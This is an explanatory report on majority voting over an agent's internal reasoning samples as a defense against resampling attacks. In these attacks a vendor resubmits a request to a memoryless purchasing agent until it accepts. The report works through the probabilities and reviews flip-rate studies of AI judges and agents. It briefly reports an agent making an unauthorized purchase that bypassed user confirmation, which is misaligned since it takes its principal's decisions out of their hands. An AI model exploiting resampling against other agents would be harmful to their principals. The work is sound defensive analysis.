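# Majority voting over internal samples as a defense against resampling of AI decisions

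## What is internal voting, and what does it defend against?

In internal voting, an AI agent privately reasons through the same decision several times and acts on the most common conclusion. Researchers developed the method to make language models more accurate. It may also protect an agent against an outside party who repeats the same request until one answer favors them.

This second problem exists because language models answer with some randomness. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually draws each token from a probability distribution instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) points out that, in theory, this sampling gives every valid output a probability above zero, so any answer could eventually appear. Agents, which are models that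 can act through tools, are random in the same way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent that completes a task once may fail when it repeats the same task.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies, and a vendor sends a quote well above the market price. The agent should reject the quote, and to keep the arithmetic easy, we assume it does so in 90% of its reasoning samples. In the other 10%, it makes a mistake, such as misreading a unit price or giving too much weight to a supposed shortage, and accepts the quote.

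Acceptance here is an *exploitable choice*, meaning an answer or action that benefits an outside party at the expense of the agent or its principal (the person or organization the agent acts for). The *single-sample probability*, p, is the chance that one reasoning sample ends in the exploitable choice. For the purchasing agent, p = 0.1.

Researchers already test agents in this position. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents a budget and told them to accept a deal only if it was within budget. The risks they identified included buying over budget and paying more than the retail price. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, treats accepting a price worse than the agent's reservation price, beyond which it would be better off with no deal, as a critical violation. Current agents seem reluctant to walk away. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026),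 where models run a business and bargain with suppliers, only 73 of 12,060 concluded honest negotiations ended without a deal. This is not an estimate of p, because a deal may well have been the right outcome in most of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a case outside the laboratory in which OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorized purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation.

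Now suppose a vendor can try again, and the purchasing agent opens a fresh session for each quote, with no memory of earlier requests. After a rejection, the vendor can send the identical quote, and the agent will consider it as if for the first time. After an acceptance, the vendor has a sale and can stop. The vendor's whole advantage is that acceptance is final and rejection is not. Such a vendor is a *resampler*, an outside party who repeats the same request to an agent with no memory of earlier attempts and keeps the result it likes. The number of *attempts*, k, is how many times the resampler submits the request.

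### What repetition does to a small probability

The vendor's chance of success follows in three steps. The agent rejects the quote on any one attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it rejects all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The vendor fails only in that case, so its chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For ten attempts at p = 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.9^10 = 1 − 0.349 = 0.651, or about 65%. The table shows more values from the same formula, both for this agent and for a more careful one (p = 0.01).

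| Attempts (k) | Vendor succeeds, p = 0.1 | Vendor succeeds, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% |

The vendor always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, and the expected number of further attempts is the same as it was at the start. The expected total, E, therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Against the purchasing agent, the vendor needs ten attempts on average, but its chance of having succeeded passes one half at the seventh (1 − 0.9^7 = 52%).

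AI researchers usually apply this formula to good outcomes. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) uses it to calculate that at least one of 110 independent samples would solve a problem 10.4% of the time if a single sample succeeds with probability 0.001, 66.9% at 0.01 and 99.6% at 0.05. The calculation assumes an "oracle verifier", a perfect judge that picks out the correct answer. Real deployments often lack such a judge. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats success at least once in k samples as an upper bound, because an agent without outside help must still choose one of its own results.

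A resampler does not have this difficulty, because the vendor can tell an acceptance from a rejection at a glance. The chance of at least one success in several attempts is therefore the vendor's actual success rate, while for the researcher it is only a ceiling. The company needs the agent to hold out every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports both how often a model succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. In one setting, an Opus model fully passed 17 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 6 of them all eight times.

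### Self-consistency, step by step

The voting procedure, called *self-consistency*, comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The usual practice was to generate one chain greedily, taking the most likely token at each step. Self-consistency instead samples several chains from the same model and returns the most frequent final answer.

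1. The agent receives the quote and generates n separate chains of reasoning from the same prompt, with the randomness switched on. This n is the *vote count*, the number of internal samples that the agent draws before it answers once.
2. A parser discards the reasoning in each chain and keeps the final answer, "accept" or "reject".
3. The agent counts the answers. Formally, it picks the answer a that maximizes the number of chains i with aᵢ = a.
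4. The agent sends the winning answer to the vendor, and only that answer.

If nine chains produce eight rejections and one acceptance, the vendor receives a rejection and doesn't learn that one chain accepted. A *run* is one complete round, from the first chain to the single answer the vendor receives. The *voted probability*, q, is the chance that this answer is the exploitable choice. Against an agent that votes, the vendor's chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − q)^k, so the defense helps to the extent that q is smaller than p. With a single vote, q equals p.

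The votes do not need to be weighted. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the chain, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the best weighted version scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain majority vote. The procedure requires no extra training or second model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can generate all the chains in parallel because they do not interact.

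The vote measures which answer the model tends to give. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Monte Carlo estimate, made by repeated random draws, of the model's distribution of answers. As samples accumulate, the winner of the vote settles on the *modal answer*, the one the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is a good one. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical test for whether an answer is the modal one, and stresses that passing the test does not make the answer correct. The purchasing agent benefits from voting because its modal answer is to reject, with 90% probability. When the most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents on hard science problems.

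Step 2 also needs care, because votes only add up if equivalent answers count as the same. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, applied majority voting to agents that navigate websites. On one of their benchmarks, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate action per step to 15.1% with twenty, and they suspect that differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. The same problem could reverse the purchasing agent's decision. Suppose that 90% of its samples are rejections, spread evenly over ten wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 9%, so a plain "accept" at 10% becomes the most common answer. To prevent this, the parser must sort every reply into "accept" or "reject" before the votes are counted.

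### Why the vote must come before the action

A model can attempt a math problem many times without changing it, but an attempt at a purchase can have lasting effects. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists committed financial transactions, deleted records and sent messages among the actions whose consequences may persist regardless of what the agent does next. If each chain could place an order while it reasoned, an order could go through before the vote. With nine chains, each with probability p = 0.1 of placing the order, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%, the same chance the vendor would get by resampling a single-chain agent nine times.

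A chain that acts can also change the situation the other chains are judging. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan et al., 2026) gives the example of several candidate runs that share one live system. If one run deletes a file, the others find it missing. Reading a record does not change it, so many chains can safely read at once. The purchasing agent may therefore let every chain consult price lists and old invoices, but no chain may place an order or write to the vendor until the votes are counted.

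Agent designers have already built similar systems. Lee and colleagues sample several candidate next actions, merge the equivalent ones and execute the most frequent. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a system for software agents that draws 16 candidates in one batch and compares only the tool call each proposes, not the reasoning behind it. The system does not always select by simple majority, but it compares the candidates before executing one, which is the order a defense against resampling needs.

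### Accuracy and defense are different aims

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question to get more correct answers. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% with a single greedy chain to 74.4%. Nobody in the experiment was trying to extract a wrong answer by repetition. The figures are also averages over many questions, so they don't show how often voting would still return a rare bad answer to a particular question.

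Stopping at 99% accuracy can be reasonable when accuracy is the only aim, but not when someone is expected to resample the agent's decisions. Reducing the purchasing agent's chance of a bad acceptance from 10% to 1% raises its accuracy on this quote by nine percentage points and the vendor's expected number of attempts from 10 to 100. A further reduction to 0.1% adds less than one point of accuracy, which few benchmarks would detect, but it again multiplies the vendor's expected attempts by ten, to 1,000.

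In the standard advice on vote counts, Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 chains capture most of the benefit, because accuracy soon levels off. That is sensible guidance for answering math questions with little compute, but it does not establish that 5 or 10 votes are enough against a patient vendor. Whether they are enough depends on how fast q falls as n grows, which must be calculated separately.

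Reliability research comes closer to the defensive concern. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. But they study natural variation and accidental faults, and exclude deliberate attacks. Under natural variation, a 1% failure occurs about once in a hundred requests, but an attacker who resamples can repeat a request until the failure occurs.

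An agent can also make errors that an attacker can't exploit. A purchasing agent that wrongly turns down fair quotes makes its principal miss good deals, but a vendor with an overpriced quote gains nothing from that error. Only the probability of mistakes that benefit someone else matters for the defense.

### What the simple model assumes

The formulas above depend on four assumptions, which later sections relax. The first is that the vendor sends the same quote each time and p stays fixed, so the vendor cannot search for a product or wording on which the agent is weaker. The second is that the chains within a run are independent of one another, and so are the runs. The statistics in *Bank-World* have a similar condition. They are probabilities for fresh attempts only if those attempts are independent and identically distributed for a given task and a fixed configuration. Ota and colleagues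 also model a language model's answers as independent draws from one distribution.

The third assumption is that neither the agent nor anyone at the company notices that the quote has come in before. The fourth is that the vendor can resubmit the quote until the agent accepts it, with no limit on requests and no penalty for rejections, so even a very small q would only delay a vendor with unlimited patience.

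## How much do AI decisions vary when the same question is repeated?

The purchasing agent's 10% was an assumption. Researchers estimate real values of p by sending a model the same input many times and counting how often the answer changes. Most of these studies use language models as judges, which compare two texts or grade one against a standard, because verdicts are short and easy to count. Fewer studies repeat whole tasks with agents that use tools.

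The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of repeated trials that do not give the most common answer. If a model picks A in 43 of 50 trials and B in 7, its flip rate is 7/50, or 14%. For a question with two possible answers, *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) defines the underlying rate as the smaller of the two answers' probabilities. The flip rate therefore estimates p for someone who wants the less common answer. Someone who wants the more common answer will probably get it on the first attempt and has little reason to resample.

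### Fifty verdicts on each question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated each question enough times to estimate its individual flip rate. The study used 29 pairs of responses to tasks in ten categories, including coding, math, ethics and roleplay. GPT-4o-mini wrote one response in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged every pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1.0, choosing the better response or calling a tie.

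The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. The medians were much lower, at 4% and 6%. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions (28%) had a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict, "tie", came up in 44% of the trials. A rate above 50% was possible only because "tie" was a third answer.

The paper lists the flip rate of every question. The table below shows the full distribution of these rates across the 58 combinations of judge and question.

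| Flip rate over 50 trials | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 14 | 25 (43%) |
| 2–10% | 6 | 4 | 10 (17%) |
| 11–20% | 4 | 3 | 7 (12%) |
| 21–40% | 4 | 6 | 10 (17%) |
| Above 40% | 4 | 2 | 6 (10%) |

(The paper's own summary gives only 8 and 10 questions with a flip rate of zero, which does not match its per-question lists.)

Few questions have a flip rate near the mean of 13.6%. The judge gave the same verdict every time on a large group of questions and changed it often on a smaller group. The 16 combinations with flip rates above 20% account for 77% of the minority verdicts in the experiment.

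The variation in flip rates between questions affects how often repeated attempts succeed. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, the chance of seeing a minority verdict at least once in ten fresh trials would be 1 − 0.864^10, or 77%. Applying the same formula to each of the 58 measured rates and averaging the results gives 45%, although the average chance of a minority verdict in a single trial is the same in both cases. The measured distribution gives a resampler fewer decisions worth attacking, but the attack almost always works on those with high flip rates, so a resampler who can choose among decisions will look for them. At a flip rate of 40%, ten trials produce at least one minority verdict 99% of the time.

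Which questions were unstable depended on the judge. On one math question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46%, while GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict. On one ethics question, GPT-4o-mini was stable, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 38%. A company therefore can't assume that a list of one model's unstable decisions holds for another model.

### What fifty trials can miss

A decision with a measured flip rate of zero can still have p above zero. If p = 0.01, 50 trials will give identical verdicts 61% of the time (0.99^50 = 0.605), yet a resampler who makes 100 attempts will succeed with probability 63%. Even a decision with p = 0.058 would show no flips in about 1 in 20 experiments of 50 trials. Some of the 25 stable combinations in the table may be safe against any realistic number of attempts, but 50 trials are too few to show which ones are.

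Short experiments make unstable decisions look steadier than they are. The flip rate is the share of answers in the smaller group, so chance imbalances can only push it down. Nowak proves that the estimate is biased low and that the bias is worst when two answers are equally likely. Measured this way, a perfect coin flip has an expected flip rate of about 44% over 50 trials and about 38% over 10. GPT-4o-mini's four least stable questions had flip rates of 44% to 46%, which is what one would expect if the model had no preference.

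### How many votes recovered the usual verdict

Yagubyan also used the 50 verdicts to simulate voting, drawing 500 random subsets of each size and measuring how often the subset's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%, averaged over all questions.

That average again combines two different groups. On the 14 questions with a mean flip rate below 10%, 3 votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. (The abstract mentions 15 votes for high-variance questions directly after the 95% figure, but the detailed results give 15 as the number for 90%.)

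If a majority vote gives the usual verdict on a decision 95% of the time, someone who wants the other verdict can still get it by repeating the question, in 20 attempts on average. The simulation also measures only how often the vote agrees with the majority of 50 trials, which could itself be a poor judgment.

Several features of the study limit how far its numbers carry over to purchasing agents:

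- Yagubyan chose closely matched responses on purpose, as a stress test. Scored separately, both sides averaged more than 9 out of 10. Rejecting a quote far above the market price should be an easier decision than choosing between two good answers.
- There were only 29 questions, and both judges are older, smaller models from one provider.
- The order of the two responses was random in each trial, so some flips may come from the order and not from the model's sampling. A vendor who resends an identical quote would not get this extra variation.

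The wording of the instructions also mattered. For ten of the questions, Yagubyan gave the judges two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases, so a value of p measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

A model's answers may vary more when it has more options to choose from. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about responsibility in healthcare, ten times under each condition, with answers on five- or seven-point scales. The median share of trials that gave a model's most common response ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. That corresponds to flip rates of 16% to 37%, but neighboring points on a scale may lead to the same action, so the rate for a plain "accept" or "reject" could be lower.

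### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero a model always picks the most likely next token, so its answers to a repeated question should in principle be identical. Yagubyan tested this with ten more trials per question. GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and its verdicts on one of them split evenly. Setting the temperature to zero is a possible alternative to voting as a defense, but on this evidence a resampler could still sometimes get a different verdict.

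The likely reason is how providers run the models. Servers process many customers' requests together, and computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes this as a hypothesis, because its experiments measured the variation but did not isolate its cause.

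Those experiments used four judges at temperature zero, all on Google's cloud platform, and repeated every comparison ten times. The judges compared the answers of ten models with a fixed baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. On the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. If the overall figure is a plain average over comparisons, about one comparison in eight was unstable (4.9/40 = 12%). The judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

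For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these flips had almost no effect on the overall rankings. No model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it in any of the ten re-runs. A ranking averages hundreds of verdicts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. This averaging does not protect an individual decision from a resampler, who needs only one favorable verdict.

### The same matrix, run twice

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models and ran the whole set only twice, at temperature zero with the same random seed. In 221 of the 4,116 combinations of model and question (5.37%), the answer was correct in one run and incorrect in the other. Out of 294 questions each, Gemini 3.7 Flash had no such changes, GPT-5.6 Sol had 7, Claude Opus 5 had 11 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

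The rate also depended on the task. Each of the seven task types has 588 combinations, so the reported counts work out to 12.4% for coding, 7.0% for tool calls and 0.2% for math. The type closest to the purchasing agent's problem is "abstention", in which the correct response is to make no tool call. The result changed in 20 abstention combinations, or 3.4%. In most of these, the model probably made a tool call in one run but not in the other. Because Lee recorded only whether an answer was correct, the figures leave out cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

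Two runs cannot show how p is distributed. If a model gives one answer with probability p and a second answer otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The 5.37% could therefore come from two very different situations:

- Every combination has p = 0.028, since 2 × 0.028 × 0.972 is about 0.054. A resampler with ten attempts would then succeed on any decision about 24% of the time.
- About 10.7% of combinations are coin flips and the rest never change, since 0.107 × 0.5 is also about 0.054. Ten attempts would then succeed 99.9% of the time on one decision in nine and never on the others.

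The repeated trials of Yagubyan and Ayyagari point toward the second situation, although neither found such a clean split.

### Models that return a probability

*Decision models* provide more evidence that flips concentrate on close calls. These models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing out any reasoning, and the software around them usually takes the most probable answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used one called Jev, from the company TypeSafe, to judge whether students' chemistry answers met particular grading criteria. They ran the same 819 cases five times. Depending on how they phrased the question, 2.9% or 3.3% of the cases changed verdict at least once. In every case that changed, Jev's mean probability for "met" was within 0.1 of 0.5.

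Other decision models were as steady or steadier. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a set of requests to Perplexity's Decider a few minutes later, it returned identical verdicts and probabilities. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) sent 50 comparisons twice to each of five decision models. Four, including a later version of Jev, made the same choice every time. The fifth, d1-ultra, made the same choice in 96% of the pairs that could be compared, and its probabilities differed by up to 0.11 between identical requests.

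The probability that a decision model reports can differ from p. If Jev puts "accept" at 30% and the software accepts only above 50%, the software rejects nearly every time, because small fluctuations do not raise 30% above the threshold. Resampling therefore almost never produces an acceptance. If a language model instead samples its reasoning and concludes "accept" in about 30% of samples, a resampler needs 3.3 attempts on average to get an acceptance.

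GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 language model tested alongside Jev, varied much more. Rao and Callison-Burch had it grade 82 cases twice at temperature 1.0, the only setting OpenAI allows for it. It gave the same verdict both times on 71 cases (87%) and changed its verdict on the other 11 (13%). The sample is small, and the cases came from harder grading scales than the chemistry test, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

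### Agents that use tools

An agent that completes a task in many steps has more chances to go wrong than a judge that gives one verdict. Researchers measure an agent's consistency with *pass^k*, a metric from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents. It is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For a single task with success probability s, pass^k is s^k, so it falls quickly as k grows unless s is close to 1.

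*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds, changing bookings and granting access to internal software. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and the test checked the resulting records for wrong, missing or extra changes. The table gives three of the results. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the pass^20 each model would have if all tasks were equally difficult for it.

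| Model | Success on one attempt | pass^20 | pass^20 if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 0.001% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 0.0002% |

For Claude Opus 5, the last column is 0.665^20. The measured value is more than a thousand times higher, which can happen only if the model is nearly certain to succeed on many tasks and much less likely to succeed on others. An agent's average success rate doesn't show this variation across tasks, just as a judge's average flip rate doesn't show how flips vary across questions.

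The models also differ in how many tasks fall between these extremes. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.35%. Subtracting its pass^20 suggests that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on nearly four tasks in five. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly separate the tasks a computer-use agent solves in every run from those it solves only in some. Inconsistency also appears with only three trials. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites results from CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, in which leading agents succeeded in all three trials less than half the time in the hardest category.

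### Which failures help a resampler

These agent results do not translate directly into values of p, because pass^k counts every kind of failure. Suppose a banking agent completes a transfer correctly in seven of eight trials. In the eighth, it might forget to file a confirmation or send money to the wrong account. Both failures lower pass^8 by the same amount, but an outsider who resubmits the request could benefit only from the misdirected payment, if the account is theirs.

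The chance that an attempt benefits the resampler, p, is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that help them. One failure in eight trials is a rate of 12.5%. If every failure benefits the resampler, the expected number of attempts is 8. If only one in five does, p is 2.5% and the expected number rises to 40. If none do, p is zero and repetition is pointless, however unreliable the agent is. Eight trials are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for one failure in eight runs from 0.3% to 53%.

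When an AI judge compares two responses, almost every reversal of its decision would benefit whoever wrote the losing response. Agents fail in more varied ways. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems, which its developers ran five times on each of six scenarios. Of the 30 runs, 25 gave the most common result for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. A vendor whose request ends in an error gains nothing from it, though it then has a reason to try again.

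Models can differ in which decisions they make inconsistently, even on the same benchmark. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical tasks where they should go ahead, divert or stop, and lets them attempt each task three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was inconsistent on tasks where it should have stopped and steadier where it should have gone ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. A purchasing agent with GLM-5.3-Flash's pattern would sometimes approve a purchase it should refuse, so a vendor could exploit it by asking again. With Claude Sonnet 5's pattern, the agent would sometimes refuse a purchase it should approve, which the vendor could not exploit.

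Most agents repeatedly failed the tasks that called for diverting. Of 13 agents, 11 got none of these tasks right all three times, and the best agent got only 11% right all three times. Such repeated failures involve little chance. If one favors an outsider, p is close to 1, so the outsider succeeds on the first attempt and voting does not help.

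## How fast does voting shrink the exploitable probability of one decision?

If the exploitable choice is the less likely answer to a yes-or-no decision, each extra pair of votes cuts its probability by a roughly constant factor. That factor depends heavily on p, the probability that a single sample makes the exploitable choice. Eleven votes are enough to stop most vendors from exploiting the purchasing agent, which accepts the overpriced quote in 10% of its samples, but an agent that accepts it in 40% would need hundreds.

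### Counting the votes

Suppose the agent draws n samples, with n odd so that the vote cannot tie. The vendor gets an acceptance if at least (n+1)/2 of the samples accept.

With three votes, a majority means two or three acceptances. Two acceptances and one rejection can come in three orders, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Three acceptances have probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The voted probability is therefore q = 3 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.028.

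The same reasoning works for any odd n. If j of the n samples accept, they can do so in C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n−j)!) different orders, and each order has probability p^j (1−p)^(n−j). Adding up every case in which the acceptances have a majority gives

q = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1−p)^(n−j), for j from (n+1)/2 to n.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) connects the formula to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when a majority of jurors is more reliable than one juror. The table applies the formula to the purchasing agent and to an agent with p = 0.4. The success rates are calculated as 1 − (1 − q)^100.

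| Votes (n) | q at p = 0.1 | Vendor succeeds within 100 attempts | q at p = 0.4 | Vendor succeeds within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.997% | 0.40 | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.028 | 94% | 0.35 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 58% | 0.32 | over 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 24% | 0.29 | over 99.99% |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 8.5% | 0.27 | over 99.99% |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 2.9% | 0.25 | over 99.99% |
| 21 | 0.0000014 | 0.01% | 0.17 | over 99.99% |
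| 101 | about 10^−24 | practically 0% | 0.021 | 88% |

The usual advice to draw 5 or 10 chains therefore gives mixed protection. With five votes, the purchasing agent rejects the quote more than 99% of the time, but a vendor with 100 attempts will probably get it accepted at least once. Eleven votes raise the vendor's expected number of attempts from 10 to about 3,400. At p = 0.4, however, the vendor needs an average of only about four attempts against eleven votes and about 48 against 101.

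### What two more votes can change

If the agent draws two more votes after the first n, they can reverse the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. The smallest majority of the n votes is m = (n+1)/2.

- "Accept" leads by one vote with probability C(n, m) p^m (1−p)^(m−1). Two new rejections, with probability (1−p)², then save the agent.
- "Reject" leads by one vote with probability C(n, m) p^(m−1) (1−p)^m. Two new acceptances, with probability p², then hand the vendor a sale.

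Subtracting the rescues from q and adding the new losses gives

q(n+2) = q(n) − (1 − 2p) × C(n, m) × (p(1−p))^m.

Going from one vote to three at p = 0.1 gives q = 0.1 − 0.8 × 1 × 0.09 = 0.028, as before. The factor 1 − 2p is positive whenever p is below one half, so every extra pair of votes lowers q. The factor is small when p is close to one half, because the losses nearly cancel the rescues. When p is above one half, the factor is negative, so extra votes raise q and help the vendor.

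Adding one vote does not always reduce q. If the agent draws four samples and breaks ties with a coin toss, q is 0.0037 + 0.0486/2 = 0.028, exactly the same as with three samples.

### Why averages fall more slowly than the formula

The formula describes one decision with one value of p. It can mislead if p is an average over many decisions, as measurements in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) show. The study had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judge the work of coding agents nine times on each grading criterion. For about a fifth of the criteria, the model gave the reference label in fewer than half of its runs. Voting made this minority label rarer, but not as fast as the formula predicts for a single p of 10.5%.

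| Votes | Measured share of minority labels | Formula at p = 0.105 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 0.3% |

A likely reason is that the group, like the questions in Yagubyan's experiment, mixes lopsided decisions with close ones. A few votes eliminate the minority label from the lopsided criteria, so most of what remains comes from the close ones. With nine votes the share falls to zero, but only because the study used the same nine runs to sort the criteria into groups. The minority label was correct here, so voting made the judge less accurate. Voting reduces an exploitable minority answer by the same arithmetic.

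Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across whole benchmarks. The error falls exponentially with the number of votes on a single question whose modal answer is correct, but only as a power law when averaged over many such questions, because some of them are near-ties. A company that knows only its agent's average p will therefore overestimate how much voting helps.

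### When p is small

A simpler rule shows how strongly q depends on p. The vendor needs some group of m samples that all accept. Any particular group does so with probability p^m, and there are C(n, m) groups, so q can be at most

C(n, (n+1)/2) × p^((n+1)/2).

The rule is also a good approximation for small p, giving 3p² for three votes, 10p³ for five and 462p⁶ for eleven. At p = 0.1, it gives 0.01 for five votes, where the exact value is 0.0086, and 0.00046 for eleven, where the exact value is 0.00030. The relative overestimate grows with n because the rule omits the requirement that the remaining samples reject.

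Because of the exponent on p, improving the agent's reasoning helps more when the agent also takes more votes. Suppose a clearer price list halves p. The vendor's chance per attempt then falls to half its previous value without voting, about an eighth with five votes, and about a sixty-fourth with eleven. For the more careful agent with p = 0.01, three votes reduce q to 0.0003, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 63% to 3%.

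### A bound for every p below one half

The small-p rule becomes too loose as p approaches one half, but another bound covers the whole range. Take any particular sequence of n votes in which j votes, more than half, are acceptances. Its probability is p^j (1−p)^(n−j). Dividing this by (p(1−p))^(n/2) leaves (p/(1−p))^(j−n/2), which is less than 1 because p is smaller than 1−p and j is larger than n/2. Each such sequence therefore has a probability below (p(1−p))^(n/2). There are 2^n possible sequences of votes in all, so

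q ≤ 2^n × (p(1−p))^(n/2) = (4p(1−p))^(n/2).

At p = 0.1, 4p(1−p) is 0.36, so each additional pair of votes multiplies the bound by 0.36. The exact values in the table fall slightly faster, with each pair multiplying them by between 0.28 and 0.33. At p = 0.4 the bound's multiplier is 0.96, which is why the values in the right half of the table fall so little.

The bound overestimates the exploitable probability. For eleven votes at p = 0.1, it gives 0.0036, twelve times the exact value. But it is useful because it can be solved for n.

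### How many votes a given number of attempts requires

Suppose the company wants the vendor's chance of success over k attempts to stay below a target δ. That chance is at most kq, since the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. It is therefore enough to have q ≤ δ/k. Substituting the bound for q and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ 2 ln(k/δ) / (−ln(4p(1−p))).

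For k = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 2 × ln(100,000) = 23.03. At p = 0.1 the denominator is 1.022, so 23 votes are enough. At p = 0.4 the denominator is 0.0408, so 565 votes are enough. The table gives the result for other cases, rounded up to the next odd number.

| p | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
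| 0.1 | 11 | 19 | 23 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 43 | 53 | 83 |
| 0.3 | 53 | 107 | 133 | 213 |
| 0.4 | 227 | 453 | 565 | 903 |
| 0.45 | 917 | 1,833 | 2,293 | 3,667 |

These vote counts are somewhat higher than necessary. For 1,000 attempts, the exact binomial sum gives 19 votes at p = 0.1 and about 445 at p = 0.4.

Across each row, the number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the vendor tries ten times as often, the purchasing agent needs only 4.5 more votes per decision. This favors the defender, because the vendor must multiply its attempts to offset a fixed number of added votes. The growth is still logarithmic at p = 0.4, although a tenfold increase in attempts there requires 113 more votes.

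Small changes in p affect the number of votes needed much more than large changes in k do. An agent with p = 0.1 that faces a million attempts needs fewer votes than an agent with p = 0.2 that faces a hundred.

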